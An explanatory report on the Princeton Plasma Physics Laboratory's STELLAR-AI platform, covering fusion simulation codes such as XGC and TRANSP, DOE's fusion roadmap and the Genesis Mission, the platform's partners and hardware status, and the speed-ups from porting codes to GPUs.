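# STELLAR-AI, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's computing platform for fusion research

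## Fusion machines and why simulating them is slow

STELLAR-AI is a computing platform for fusion research that the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory, launched on January 22, 2026. It combines supercomputers with machine learning to speed up the simulations needed to design fusion reactors. The name stands for "Simulation, Technology, and Experiment Leveraging Learning-Accelerated Research enabled by AI" (*PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research*, Nuclear News, 2026).

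### Fusion and three machines for it

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only when great heat makes them collide at high speed. The temperature inside a fusion machine must exceed 150 million degrees Celsius, ten times that of the sun's centre, according to Kremen's PPPL news release *New plasma escape mechanism could protect fusion vessels from excessive heat* (2024). At much lower temperatures, a gas becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles formed when electrons break free of their atoms. To serve as a power source, the plasma must also meet conditions for density and confinement, which DOE Office of Science's *FES Research* lists beside temperature.

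Magnets can supply the confinement. A charged particle in a magnetic field circles around a field line and slides along it, but moves across it only slowly. If the lines form a ring, the particle can travel around it without hitting a wall. Particles still drift sideways out of a plain ring, so the lines also have to twist around the ring like the stripes on a candy cane. The main types of machine differ in how they produce that twist.

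A tokamak uses the plasma itself to help produce a twisted magnetic field. According to DOE, one set of coils makes a field that runs the long way around the doughnut. A magnet in the central hole drives a current through the plasma, and this current adds a field that runs the short way around, so the combined field twists. ITER, the multinational machine under assembly in France, is a tokamak. PPPL's main experiment, the National Spherical Torus Experiment-Upgrade (NSTX-U), is a spherical tokamak, which works on the same principle but is more compact, closer in shape to a cored apple than to a doughnut.

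Lyman Spitzer conceived the stellarator at Princeton in 1951, and much of its early development took place at what is now PPPL. Its complicated, twisted external coils generate the twisting field, so no current has to be driven through the plasma. This makes stellarators more stable than tokamaks, according to *Research Codes*, a set of descriptions by PPPL physicists, but historically they have confined plasma less well. They are also hard to build. DOE notes that manufacturers have to wind large coils to millimetre precision.

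An ideal tokamak looks the same from every angle around its ring, so a code (in fusion research, a large program that solves the equations for a plasma or a machine) can often calculate one slice and treat the rest as identical. A stellarator lacks this symmetry, so the same shortcut doesn't work. Its designers must also search a huge number of possible shapes, and small changes in shape can alter the plasma in ways that are hard to predict.

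### From nanoseconds to minutes

The events that matter in a fusion plasma range from millimetres to metres in size and from nanoseconds to hundreds of seconds in duration. A deuterium ion in a magnetic field as strong as ITER's circles its field line about once every 25 nanoseconds, while a large machine has to hold its plasma for minutes.

A three-dimensional grid with millimetre spacing has a thousand cells along each metre, and so a billion in each cubic metre. A hundred seconds is a hundred billion nanoseconds, so simulating one cubic metre of plasma for that long in one-nanosecond steps would take 10²⁰ cell updates. ITER's plasma will fill several hundred cubic metres.

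Extra processors help with the cells, since each processor can take a share of them. They help much less with the time steps, which have to run in order because each one starts from the result of the previous one. If a computer finished each step in a thousandth of a second, the hundred billion steps would take just over three years.

This count is too low because it treats all the plasma in a cell as moving together. Particles at the same spot have different velocities, so a full description needs three numbers for velocity as well as three for position. Allowing just ten values for each velocity component would multiply the work by another thousand. No computer resolves all of this at once, so physicists write separate codes, each of which keeps the scales that matter for one question and drops or approximates the others.

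### Three codes from one laboratory

PPPL began developing TRANSP, its most widely used code, in the late 1970s. It also took part in DOE's Exascale Computing Project, which prepared scientific codes for the largest computers. PPPL's computational department lists two petaflop computers (a quadrillion operations a second) that its scientists can use through Princeton University. One of them, a university cluster named Stellar, is a different system from STELLAR-AI.

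M3D-C1 is a code for studying plasma stability. It treats the plasma as an electrically conducting fluid, an approach known as magnetohydrodynamics, and calculates density, temperature, flow and magnetic field at each point of a mesh, without tracking individual particles. *Simulations of internal kink modes and sawtooth crashes for SPARC baseline-like scenarios* (Wang, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) applied it to SPARC, a compact tokamak that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed with the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The simulations started from a plasma with a field of 12.2 tesla and a current of 8.7 million amperes. They used a mesh of up to about 56,000 elements and fixed values for how readily heat and particles spread.

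In its quicker, linear mode, the code calculates how fast a small disturbance grows. Here the fastest-growing disturbance was a kink, a sideways shift of the hot core. The full calculation follows what the disturbance does next, which in this case was a sawtooth crash, a sudden flattening of the pressure in the core. Central pressure fell by 20 to 30 percent in a barely unstable plasma and by as much as 40 to 50 percent in the baseline case. Wang and colleagues present this as a qualitative result. Their model treats ions and electrons as a single fluid and omits external heating and the fast helium nuclei that fusion produces. M3D-C1 can also simulate stellarators, starting from a balance between magnetic field and pressure calculated by another code. However, some of its more detailed physics has not yet been fully verified in that geometry, according to *Nonlinear magnetohydrodynamic modeling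 of ideal ballooning modes in high-β Wendelstein 7-X plasmas* (2026).

TRANSP models a slower process, the flow of heat and particles from the core outwards over a whole experiment. *TRANSP integrated modeling code for interpretive and predictive analysis of tokamak plasmas* (2024), by the code's developers Pankin, Breslau and colleagues, describes two ways to use it. In interpretive mode, a physicist enters measurements from a past experiment, and the code works out how energy must have moved to produce them. In predictive mode, theoretical models of transport replace some of the measurements, and the code calculates how temperature, density and rotation will develop.

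TRANSP is fast because it simplifies the plasma's geometry. It represents the plasma as nested surfaces, smooth and symmetric, like the layers of an onion bent into a ring. Each surface has a single temperature and density, so most of the calculation runs along one line from the centre to the edge. The time step starts by default at a millisecond, and the code shortens it and repeats the step when a calculation fails. This approach leaves out magnetic islands, where the surfaces break up, and the contact between plasma and wall. Physicists evidently accept these limits, since Pankin and colleagues count about 10,000 runs a year. The code supports 55 tokamak configurations.

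Both of these descriptions become unreliable near the edge of the plasma. Particles there strike walls, cool and escape, so the plasma is too far from equilibrium for the usual fluid equations to hold. XGC instead moves a very large number of computational particles through the magnetic field, adds up their charge on a mesh, calculates the resulting electric field, and moves them again. Its main simplification is to average over each particle's fast circling and track only the centre of the circle. This cuts the six dimensions of position and velocity to five and removes the need to resolve the fastest motion. The inputs are the magnetic field, the shape of the wall, the heating power, and starting profiles of density and temperature. The outputs are the turbulence and the heat and particles that reach the wall.

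Simulating fusion plasma still takes enormous computing power. For *Gyrokinetic projection of the divertor heat-flux width from present tokamaks to ITER*, Chang, Ku and colleagues (2017) simulated ITER's edge with 300 billion particles, using 90 percent of Titan, then a leading US supercomputer, for a few days. The run covered about half a millisecond of plasma time. If it took three days, simulating a hundred seconds at that rate would take roughly 1,500 years. Half a millisecond was enough for their purpose only because turbulence settles much faster at the edge than in the core, where it was still developing when the run ended.

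### What XGC changed for ITER

That run was meant to find out where ITER's exhaust heat will land. Heat and particles that escape the plasma follow field lines down to the divertor, a ring of armoured plates at the bottom of the chamber. They arrive in a narrow strip, and the narrower it is, the more intense the heating. In existing tokamaks, the strip shrinks as the part of the magnetic field that runs the short way around the plasma gets stronger. If this trend holds for ITER, the strip there would be about a millimetre wide or less.

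If the strip were that narrow, the heat reaching the plates would exceed the 10 megawatts per square metre they can take continuously, unless something spread it first. Operators can make the plasma near the plates radiate away much of its energy, but with a one-millimetre strip this requires a very dense plasma edge. High density can worsen confinement or end the discharge abruptly.

Chang's group first ran XGC on six discharges from three US tokamaks, and the widths the code calculated fell within the error range of the experimental trend. For ITER, the same code gave a width of 5.9 millimetres. A 2026 PPPL article gives the widening as 12 times, Kremen's release gives 10, and the original paper gives about 6.

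The disagreement turns out to be mostly about the baseline. In a follow-up, Chang, Ku and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing a new predictive scaling formula for ITER's divertor heat-load width*, reported both ratios: over 6 times the largest value that any of the earlier formulas gives for ITER, and about 12 times the value from one particular formula, fitted to data from all the tokamaks. In that formula the width in millimetres is 0.63 × B⁻¹·¹⁹, where B is the strength of the short-way-round field in tesla. ITER's 1.21 tesla gives 0.50 millimetres, and 5.9 divided by 0.50 is indeed about 12. Six is the safer number to quote, since it holds against the most favourable of the older predictions. (All these widths refer to the outer edge of the plasma at mid-height. Physicists trace the heat back there along the field lines so that they can compare machines with different divertors.)

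In the simulations, ITER departs from the trend at full current because the ratio of the plasma's radius to the size of the ions' orbits is much larger than in present machines. The large ratio weakens the sheared flows that normally break up turbulence at the edge. Long, connected streams of turbulence then carry heat sideways with the electrons and widen the strip. Field strength alone doesn't explain the widening, since Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at MIT, reached ITER's field strength and still had a narrow strip, and XGC simulations reproduced that result. Size alone doesn't explain it either. When Chang and colleagues simulated ITER at a third of its full current, the width was 2.2 millimetres, close to the old formula's 1.7.

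Experimental evidence gives this mechanism some support. In *Broadening of the Divertor Heat Flux Profile* (2024), Ernst, Bortolon and colleagues increased the turbulence at the plasma edge in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The exhaust layer nearly doubled in width, and XGC reproduced the result quantitatively, with electrons carrying the extra heat. This is good evidence that turbulence can widen the strip and that XGC captures how it does so. The experiment does not test the factor of six, which depends on conditions that only ITER will reach.

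The ITER simulations also had to start from a plasma that nobody has made. The first profiles, from a simpler code, sent about 700 megawatts to the outer divertor plates when about 100 was plausible, so the group weakened them by hand three times until the power roughly balanced. The simulations left out fluctuations of the magnetic field and covered only "attached" conditions, in which hot plasma reaches the plates directly and which ITER will have to avoid at high power. Chang and colleagues asked readers to treat the prediction with caution. Still, it means ITER's planners may have a wider range of safe operating conditions than the old trend allowed. Kremen reported that later simulations added another 30 percent to the width.

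The 2020 follow-up shows how physicists can reuse results that take this much computing to produce. The group used a machine-learning program to search for a formula that fitted all the experimental and simulated widths, which took an hour on a laptop. Several formulas fitted about equally well, with typical errors of 16 to 19 percent. But for an ITER plasma in the gap between present machines and full-current ITER, five of the formulas gave widths from 0.86 to 2.77 millimetres. The group needed a new XGC run, which gave 2.65 millimetres, to show that the simplest formula was the best.

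STELLAR-AI relies on surrogates, which are fast models trained on the results of a slow code to estimate what that code would return. It also involves a digital twin, a computer model of one particular machine, kept up to date with data from that machine.

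## What was launched in January 2026, and for whom

PPPL announced STELLAR-AI on January 22, 2026, to address two delays in fusion design. Tomorrow's World Today reported that a high-fidelity simulation, which models much of the physics in detail, can take months even on the world's most powerful supercomputers. PPPL said that training an AI system to design a machine can also take months. A designer who changes the shape of a magnet may therefore wait months to learn whether the change helped.

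PPPL expects the platform to cut simulation times substantially, though Nuclear News gave no target figure in its report on the launch. The laboratory also wants to develop AI programs "capable of designing an ideal fusion system" and to connect computers directly to experiments such as NSTX-U, so that researchers can analyse data while an experiment is running. Projects already using the STELLAR-AI name include a digital twin of NSTX-U and StellFoundry, which applies AI to stellarator design.

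Jonathan Menard, PPPL's deputy director for research, called fusion "a complex system of systems" and said that AI and high-performance computing were needed to make a plant economic to build and run. A change that helps one part of a plant can harm another, and separate codes for each part won't reveal the conflict. For example, in a plant that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, a layer called the blanket surrounds the plasma. It turns the energy of escaping neutrons into heat, breeds new tritium from lithium, and shields the magnets. A coolant that suits the turbines may corrode the blanket's structure or make the tritium harder to recover. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists the lack of a validated computer model of a whole plant among the gaps that must still be closed to achieve fusion power.

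PPPL titled its release *PPPL launches STELLAR-AI platform to accelerate fusion energy research*, according to IPR Library's *FYI* (2026), a news list for fusion researchers. Collins (2026) instead credited the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the laboratory, writing in *DOE to Combine AI, HPC Capabilities to Accelerate Fusion Energy Research* that DOE had unveiled the platform. DOE's planning documents give a different impression of the hardware than the word "launches," which suggests a working system.

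### The partners

PPPL leads the project, and the announcement describes specific roles for three partners. Princeton University, which manages the laboratory, helps with operations, research software and user training. The chip maker NVIDIA works on the codes' performance, and Microsoft contributes cloud computing. The other academic partners are the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other DOE national laboratories also take part.

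The four fusion companies on the list work on quite different machines:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, which DOE expects to start operating within two to three years.
- General Atomics operates the DIII-D tokamak for DOE.
- Type One Energy is developing stellarators. It has chosen the site of a former coal power plant in East Tennessee for Infinity One, a mid-sized machine meant to reduce the risks of a later power plant.
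- Realta Fusion is working on the magnetic mirror, a straight machine in which stronger fields at the two ends reflect particles back towards the middle.

This variety makes a shared platform harder to build. TRANSP represents plasma as symmetric rings, which suit a tokamak better than a stellarator, and a straight machine has no ring. A surrogate is also limited to the kinds of plasma in its training data if it is to be reliable. Companies with different machines can still share computers, data formats and much of the engineering software.

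The UK Atomic Energy Authority, Britain's public fusion research body, is the foreign partner on the list. It operates MAST Upgrade, a spherical tokamak like NSTX-U, and has a separate agreement with PPPL about linking STELLAR-AI to a British supercomputer.

### What the Genesis Mission asks for

STELLAR-AI is also part of the Genesis Mission, a much larger federal programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The order calls for a single AI platform that draws on decades of federally funded scientific datasets. DOE is to use these data to train foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It is also to create AI agents, which are programs that can test hypotheses and carry out parts of a research project by themselves. The stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research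 within ten years.

Shantenu Jha, who heads PPPL's Computational Sciences Department, described Genesis as a way to combine DOE's existing experiments, supercomputers, data archives and AI models. According to Nuclear News, STELLAR-AI will add fusion codes, data and scientific models to this national system. A researcher elsewhere could then, in principle, use a plasma code or a set of NSTX-U measurements without building a private connection to Princeton.

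In February 2026, DOE named 26 science and technology challenges for Genesis, including "Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy". Research productivity has no agreed unit, so it will be difficult to tell whether Genesis has doubled it. DOE's roadmap also requires candidate fusion projects to certify a concrete "AI Advantage" in a particular piece of work, which is narrower and would be easier to check. For a simulation code, that might mean reaching an equally accurate answer in less time. DOE doesn't specify how large the advantage must be or who will judge it.

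DOE named STELLAR-AI in the first version of the fusion roadmap in October 2025, a month before the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. Nuclear News nonetheless describes the platform as developed under that mission.

### A digital platform for all of fusion

The roadmap is the U.S. Department of Energy's plan for helping private companies build fusion pilot plants in the 2030s. The department published the first version, the *Fusion Science & Technology Roadmap*, in October 2025 and the final version in June 2026. Both divide the work into a near term of two to three years, a mid term of three to five and a long term of five to ten. Most of the plan concerns physical facilities, such as test stands for materials and for tritium, but one of its ten "key actions" is to build an "AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform".

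DOE describes the platform as an integrating layer of shared software libraries, data formats and interfaces that let separate models work together. Despite its name, it is not a single computer or program. The June version lists components including improved algorithms for existing codes, foundation models for plasmas and materials, surrogates, and digital twins that could help control a machine in real time.

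DOE's near-term priorities include data standards and access to its largest computers. A tokamak, a furnace for testing metals and a loop for processing tritium produce different measurements, and their operators record them in different ways. A model can't learn from all three until there are common formats and a common way to describe what each number means. The computers include Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and the machines of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. The American Science Cloud, a DOE project for sharing data and computing, would connect them to the experiments.

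In the mid term, data from each facility would feed a digital twin of that facility. The twins would inform surrogates and other simplified models that run fast enough for engineers to compare many versions of a plant. In the long term, DOE wants a digital twin of an entire power plant, including the plasma, the materials, the tritium systems and the turbines. Its predictions would have to match measurements from prototypes, within stated margins of error, during normal operation, sudden changes and faults. Nobody can test this until suitable prototypes exist.

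DOE supports the plan with examples of what AI has already done for fusion. Researchers used AI on KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, to predict and avoid disruptions, in which the plasma abruptly loses stability. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained surrogate models of turbulence at the plasma edge cut some calculations from several hours to a fraction of a millisecond, a speed-up of as much as 100 million times. That best-case figure compares one run of the trained model with one run of the slower method, so it excludes the work of producing the training data.

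Two other examples involve STELLAR-AI's partners. General Atomics leads a group that built an open platform for data from DIII-D and from MAST, the British machine that preceded MAST Upgrade. PPPL leads a project that collects records of past plasma discharges to train models for improving a machine's performance. DOE does not connect any of this work to STELLAR-AI.

### A cluster in the roadmap, a platform at the launch

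In both versions of the roadmap, DOE says in almost the same words that PPPL, "along with NVIDIA and IBM", is leading an effort to establish a supercomputing cluster for fusion called Stellar-AI. A cluster is a group of computers linked to work on one problem. Companies, universities and national laboratories are to use this cluster as a common hub, and its graphics processors are meant to train foundation models.

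The roadmap's description is narrower than what PPPL announced in January, which included codes, research projects, a connection to an experiment and a group of partners, as well as computers. The named partners also differ. Both versions of the roadmap mention IBM, but it is not among the partners Nuclear News named. That list includes Microsoft, which the roadmap's sentence omits. Nuclear News introduced its list with "among", so the list may be incomplete and IBM may still be involved, but its role, if any, is unclear.

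The finalized roadmap also includes an inventory of computing and AI resources, which the October version did not have. These are the entries that matter most for STELLAR-AI:

| Resource | Stage in June 2026 | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Aurora and NERSC | Existing or under construction | Near term |
| PPPL's clusters, Stellar and Traverse | Existing or under construction | Near term |
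| "Stellar-AI Upgrade" at PPPL | Planned | Near term |
| Links between DOE's fusion facilities and its large computers | Planned | Near term |
| AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform | Planned | Mid term |
| Complete set of foundation models and digital twins | Need identified | Mid term |
| Digital twin of a whole facility | Need identified | Long term |

Nearly five months after the launch, DOE still counted the Stellar-AI cluster as planned equipment. It briefly describes the cluster as a major upgrade, with graphics processors, of Stellar, the Princeton cluster that PPPL's scientists already use. Stellar and Stellar-AI have separate entries, but the description suggests that the new hardware will extend Stellar rather than form a separate cluster.

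The near term lasts two to three years from June 2026, until mid-2028 or mid-2029. DOE gives no date for the upgrade, so it could arrive sooner.

The roadmap isn't entirely consistent on this point. A page after the inventory, DOE describes the cluster in the present tense, as a new model of scientific computing with "buy-in from the technology industry". The sentence about PPPL "leading an effort" could be left over from October. The inventory is better evidence because DOE added it for the final version to record what exists and what doesn't. PPPL's word "launches" therefore fits the initiative and its research projects better than it fits the cluster.

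Other changes between the two versions concern the cluster's context more than the cluster itself. In the October version, DOE traced its interest in AI to a 2018 advisory report and its earlier supercomputing programme. In the June version, it framed the whole chapter around the Genesis Mission and called the Digital Convergence Platform the fusion programme's central contribution to that mission. It also added an icon to every milestone that depends on Genesis or would benefit greatly from it.

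DOE also became more cautious in places. In June it often wrote that it "plans to" deliver particular test facilities, where in October it had written "will". The June chapter on AI omits October's forecast that within a decade AI could provide digital twins of fusion machines, leading to energy systems that optimise themselves. It also omits the statement that researchers hoped to build digital twins of private companies' experiments as well as DOE's own. Digital twins are still a large part of the plan.

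The final version is firmer in another respect, because DOE now commits to reporting progress on its milestones at least once a year. One near-term milestone is to connect AI and large computers to NSTX-U, DIII-D and a materials experiment at Oak Ridge, as a step towards real-time digital twins. PPPL wants STELLAR-AI to do much the same, so DOE's annual reports may become a useful check on the platform.

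### Money and access

Neither version of the roadmap commits DOE to specific funding levels, and both state that future funding depends on Congress. The U.S. Department of Energy's June 9 press release, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), adds that DOE's ability to meet the timelines also depends on future partnerships with private companies. The Stellar-AI cluster's place in the inventory shows that DOE considers it useful and expects to have it, but not that anyone has agreed to pay for it.

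No public budget for STELLAR-AI could be found as of early December 2026. DOE's reference to buy-in from the technology industry suggests that companies are contributing, but the contribution could be cash, discounted chips, cloud time or engineers' work. Without a budget figure, it is impossible to say how large the cluster will be or how much of it the public will pay for.

No access rules or user numbers were found either. The announcement and the roadmap describe a shared resource, and Princeton's role in training users implies that PPPL expects users from outside the laboratory. But it is unclear whether a company that isn't a partner can apply for computing time, or at what price. There are also no published terms on who may use a model trained on data contributed by a partner.

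That last question matters because fusion companies compete. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Type One Energy and Realta Fusion all belong to DOE's Milestone Program, which pays companies only after they reach agreed technical and business goals. Work under that programme is proprietary. But foundation models improve with large and varied data, and some of the most valuable measurements of the next few years will come from private machines such as SPARC.

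DOE has dealt with parts of this problem elsewhere. Under its INFUSE programme, companies apply for help from national laboratories and universities and contribute 20 percent of the cost. By August 2025, DOE had made 127 awards supporting 38 companies, worth $30.3 million in total and averaging about $240,000 each. The roadmap also calls for a central repository of fusion data with "tiered access", which would let some users see more of the data than others. Either arrangement could serve as a model for STELLAR-AI, but neither DOE nor PPPL has said that it will.

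Another possible way to get data from companies has become less certain. In October, DOE proposed a programme called Private Facility Research, in which publicly funded scientists would run experiments on companies' machines and publish all the results. Those results could then have been used to train shared models. DOE described the programme as only a pilot that still needed a 2026 budget, and left it out of the summary of partnership programmes in the finalized roadmap.

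## The computers, and running existing codes faster

Nuclear News reported that PPPL's platform will rely on central processing units (CPUs), graphics processing units (GPUs) and quantum processing units (QPUs). Fusion codes already run on CPUs and GPUs, often on both at once, but the role of the QPUs is much less clearly defined.

### What each processor does well

A CPU is the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. A large one has a hundred or so powerful cores, and each core can follow its own instructions and choose its next step based on the last result. That suits programs with many decisions and special cases. TRANSP, the whole-experiment code, is one of these because it uses many different physics models. PPPL's *Accounts and Allocations*, a guide for the laboratory's computer users, lists an on-demand TRANSP service on Portal, which gives access to more than 6,000 Intel and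 AMD cores.

A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to colour the pixels of a screen, but the same design works for any program that repeats one calculation for every cell or particle. XGC, the particle code for the plasma's edge, suits a GPU because it can move huge numbers of particles at the same time. Training a neural network also suits a GPU, since it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. C.S. Chang, who led the XGC simulations of ITER, called a GPU-dominated computer "ideal" for studies of AI and machine learning (Princeton University, *Princeton’s new supercomputer, Traverse, to accelerate scientific discovery in fusion research*). DOE likewise assigns foundation-model training to the planned cluster's GPUs.

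Plasma simulations usually need more precise arithmetic than AI does. Neural networks can use numbers with only a few digits, while plasma codes usually work in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Chip makers can fit far more low-precision units on a chip, so a GPU that is excellent for AI may be mediocre for an existing plasma code. NVIDIA advertises its latest platform, Vera Rubin, for both jobs, promising "native double-precision" performance and systems with up to 144 GPUs in a rack (company release reproduced by Design & Reuse, 2026). To estimate how fast STELLAR-AI will run today's codes, one would need to know its double-precision speed as well as its number of GPUs.

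A quantum processor stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Its programs make these combinations interfere so that measuring the qubits is more likely to give a right answer. For certain problems, such as calculating how electrons behave in a molecule, a large and reliable quantum processor should outperform any ordinary computer. Fusion research has some such problems, for example in the chemistry of wall materials.

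The plasma codes are a poorer match for quantum computers. Their equations are nonlinear, because the plasma changes the fields that act on it, whereas qubits evolve linearly. The codes can also produce billions of numbers, but measuring a hundred qubits gives only a hundred bits, and the program must run again to get another hundred.

STELLAR-AI's quantum processors (QPUs) are so far only planned, and no public source specifies a chip, a supplier, a number of qubits or a fusion task for them. PPPL's computing department includes quantum information science in its research, but that doesn't show that the laboratory has a quantum computer. DOE's roadmap names IBM in connection with the cluster, and IBM makes quantum processors. That might explain the mention of QPUs, although DOE doesn't say so.

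### The hardware record

As of early December 2026, public sources give no chip model, processor count, speed or start date for a new STELLAR-AI machine. The best evidence of its status is still DOE's June inventory, which lists it as planned.

STELLAR-AI sounds further along in September than it did in June. *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026), a September press release from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), describes it in the present tense as a platform "operated with support from Princeton University". In the same release, Jonathan Menard of PPPL ranks it, with Britain's SUNRISE supercomputer, among the most capable computing systems designed for fusion research. Nobody outside the project can check that ranking without knowing what STELLAR-AI contains. The platform may already be running on Princeton's older clusters while the new equipment is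 on its way. This would reconcile the June and September descriptions, but neither laboratory has confirmed it.

The names make this harder to follow. Stellar, without the "AI", is one of Princeton's older clusters, and Traverse is another.

| | Traverse | Stellar | STELLAR-AI's new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 184 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, with IBM POWER9 CPUs | More than 50,000 Intel and AMD CPU cores | GPUs, model and number unpublished |
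| Other processors | None listed | Some NVIDIA A100 and V100 GPUs | Unpublished |
| Speed | 1.4 petaflops | Petaflop class | Unpublished |

Princeton opened Traverse on September 30, 2019, in its High-Performance Computing Research Center. The cluster has 46 nodes, each with four V100 GPUs. Each GPU can perform about 7.8 trillion double-precision operations a second, so all 184 can perform about 1.4 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). The GPUs therefore account for practically all of the cluster's published speed, and a code that runs only on the CPUs gets almost none of it.

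Curt Hillegas, who led the purchase of Traverse, called it "a mini version" of Summit, then the leading supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Traverse was partly a place where research groups could adapt their codes to GPUs at Princeton before moving to Summit and its successors, which had far more GPUs.

Stellar, by contrast, consists mainly of CPUs, with GPUs only on some specialised nodes. PPPL directs people whose software runs efficiently on many GPUs to Traverse, and those whose software runs efficiently on many CPUs to Stellar. Both clusters are used for whole-device modelling, which joins codes together to simulate a complete plasma. Stellar has few GPUs, and those in Traverse use a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, which helps to explain DOE's plan for a GPU upgrade of Stellar.

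Microsoft's cloud would add computers that PPPL doesn't own. A researcher would package a code with all the software it needs, send it to one of Microsoft's data centres, and pay for the hours it runs with money or donated credit. The main benefit is temporary capacity. For example, a group that needs a thousand simulations of slightly different magnet shapes to train a surrogate could rent many machines for a week and run the simulations at the same time, because they don't depend on each other.

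A single very large simulation is harder to move to the cloud because its processors exchange data at every time step and need an unusually fast network between them. Cloud companies also rent out machines with such networks, but these are scarcer and more expensive than ordinary servers. Copying 100 terabytes of results over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 22 hours at full speed, so it often makes more sense to analyse the data where they are. The amount, type and cost of the computing that Microsoft will provide are not public.

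### Adapting a code to GPUs

The most direct way to speed up a simulation is to solve the same equations on faster hardware. A designer then doesn't have to worry whether a trained approximation still holds for an unusual fusion device. But someone has to adapt the code first, which can take years if the code is large.

A program written for CPUs does not use a GPU automatically. The two chips usually have separate memories, so the program has to copy data to the GPU, start small programs called kernels there, and copy back whatever the CPU needs. Copying data and starting kernels take time, and on a small job they can take more time than the GPU saves. The data also need to be arranged so that the GPU reads neighbouring numbers in memory, which is much faster than reading scattered ones. If neighbouring particles need different instructions, some of the arithmetic units sit idle while others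 work.

Programmers can avoid some of the labour with directives, which are notes in the code that tell the compiler which loops to run on the GPU. This is sometimes easy. In *Acceleration of three-dimensional Tokamak magnetohydrodynamical code with graphics processing unit*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) reported significant speed-ups of a tokamak code called CLTx "with very few modifications". They checked the double-precision results on a tearing mode, an instability in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect.

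Haahr, Haugbølle and colleagues (2025), in *GPU accelerated MHD in the DISPATCH framework using directive-based programming*, also relied on directives, but they had to completely restructure their code for astrophysical plasmas. DISPATCH divides space into patches and updates them at different times. Starting GPU kernels for one patch after another wasted time, so the group gathered the patches into "bunches" and updated each bunch together. The restructured code also ran faster on CPUs, so some of what looks like a gain from new hardware can come from restructuring the software.

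Developers moved only part of the work in M3D-C1, PPPL's code for plasma stability, to GPUs. *Hybrid simulation of energetic particles interacting with magnetohydrodynamics* (2021) describes a version that adds fast particles to the fluid model. Using 24 V100 GPUs, it advanced 16 million particles through 50 steps about 11 times faster than before, with the same algorithm. The fluid calculations stayed in the original code. They involve solving a huge set of linked equations, which is much harder to divide among a GPU's thousands of small units because the answer at one point of the mesh depends on the answers elsewhere.

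The part of a code that isn't accelerated limits the overall speedup. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose particle pushing took 90 percent of a run. Making it 11 times faster would speed up the whole run 5.5 times. If it took half, the whole run would be only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast GPU could at most double the run's speed. The 2021 paper identifies particle pushing as the slowest part of the particle module, but not necessarily of the whole simulation.

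Adding more GPUs to a problem of fixed size eventually stops helping. *Vidyut3d* (2025) describes a fluid code for plasmas outside fusion that ran about a hundred times faster on GPUs than on CPUs. When its developers divided a fixed problem among more GPUs, performance got worse beyond 40, because each GPU had less to calculate while copying data between CPU and GPU and sending messages between GPUs still took time. A larger problem would have made use of more GPUs. For a reactor designer, it is therefore often easier to use extra GPUs to run a bigger simulation than to finish the same one sooner.

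Physicists tend to use extra computing speed to simulate more detail. CGYRO, a plasma turbulence code, ran five times faster on the Frontier supercomputer than on Summit, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024). The team used the added power for a finer grid that could capture how the fuel's ions interact with electrons. This improves the physics but doesn't necessarily produce results sooner.

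CGYRO also had to be adapted again when it moved from Summit to Frontier, because Summit had NVIDIA GPUs and Frontier has AMD ones. STELLAR-AI's users will probably face the same difficulty. Traverse uses NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA is likely to supply the new cluster because it is taking part in the project. DOE's larger machines include Frontier and Aurora, which has Intel GPUs, so a code that runs on all of these machines has to work with hardware from three manufacturers.

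AI has begun to reduce the labour of writing GPU code. *Accelerating high-fidelity gyrokinetic fusion simulations with iGENE* (October 2026) describes a code that, like XGC, averages over each particle's fast circling. The paper discloses that the developers used Anthropic's Claude Code for parts of the program, including custom GPU kernels for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves. The developers reviewed and verified all of the code themselves. Such checks matter because a faulty kernel can run very fast and return a plausible wrong answer. Haahr and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the GPU and CPU versions on standard problems, including a shock wave in a tube.

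The reported speedup also depends on how many CPU cores are used in the comparison. One GPU running the full GPU version was 9.8 times faster than 12 CPU cores running the CPU version. If the work divides evenly among cores, the GPU would be about 5 times faster than 24 cores and nearly 120 times faster than one.

### NVIDIA's cuPlasma

On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA introduced cuPlasma, a library of ready-made routines that other programs can use to simulate how plasma responds to magnetic fields and radiation. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026), it cut the run time of a three-dimensional fusion simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells from four months to just over four days. NVIDIA compared 60 of its Rubin GPUs with 60 CPU-based systems and put the speed-up at 30 times.

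The figures are consistent, since four months is about 122 days and a thirtieth of that is 4.1 days. The comparison was between 60 GPUs and 60 CPU systems, so each GPU did the work of 30 CPU systems on average. Each GPU handled about 37 million cells. Sixty GPUs would fill less than half of one of the 144-GPU racks that NVIDIA's partners offer. At this speed, a group could run about 30 versions of a design in the time that one used to take.

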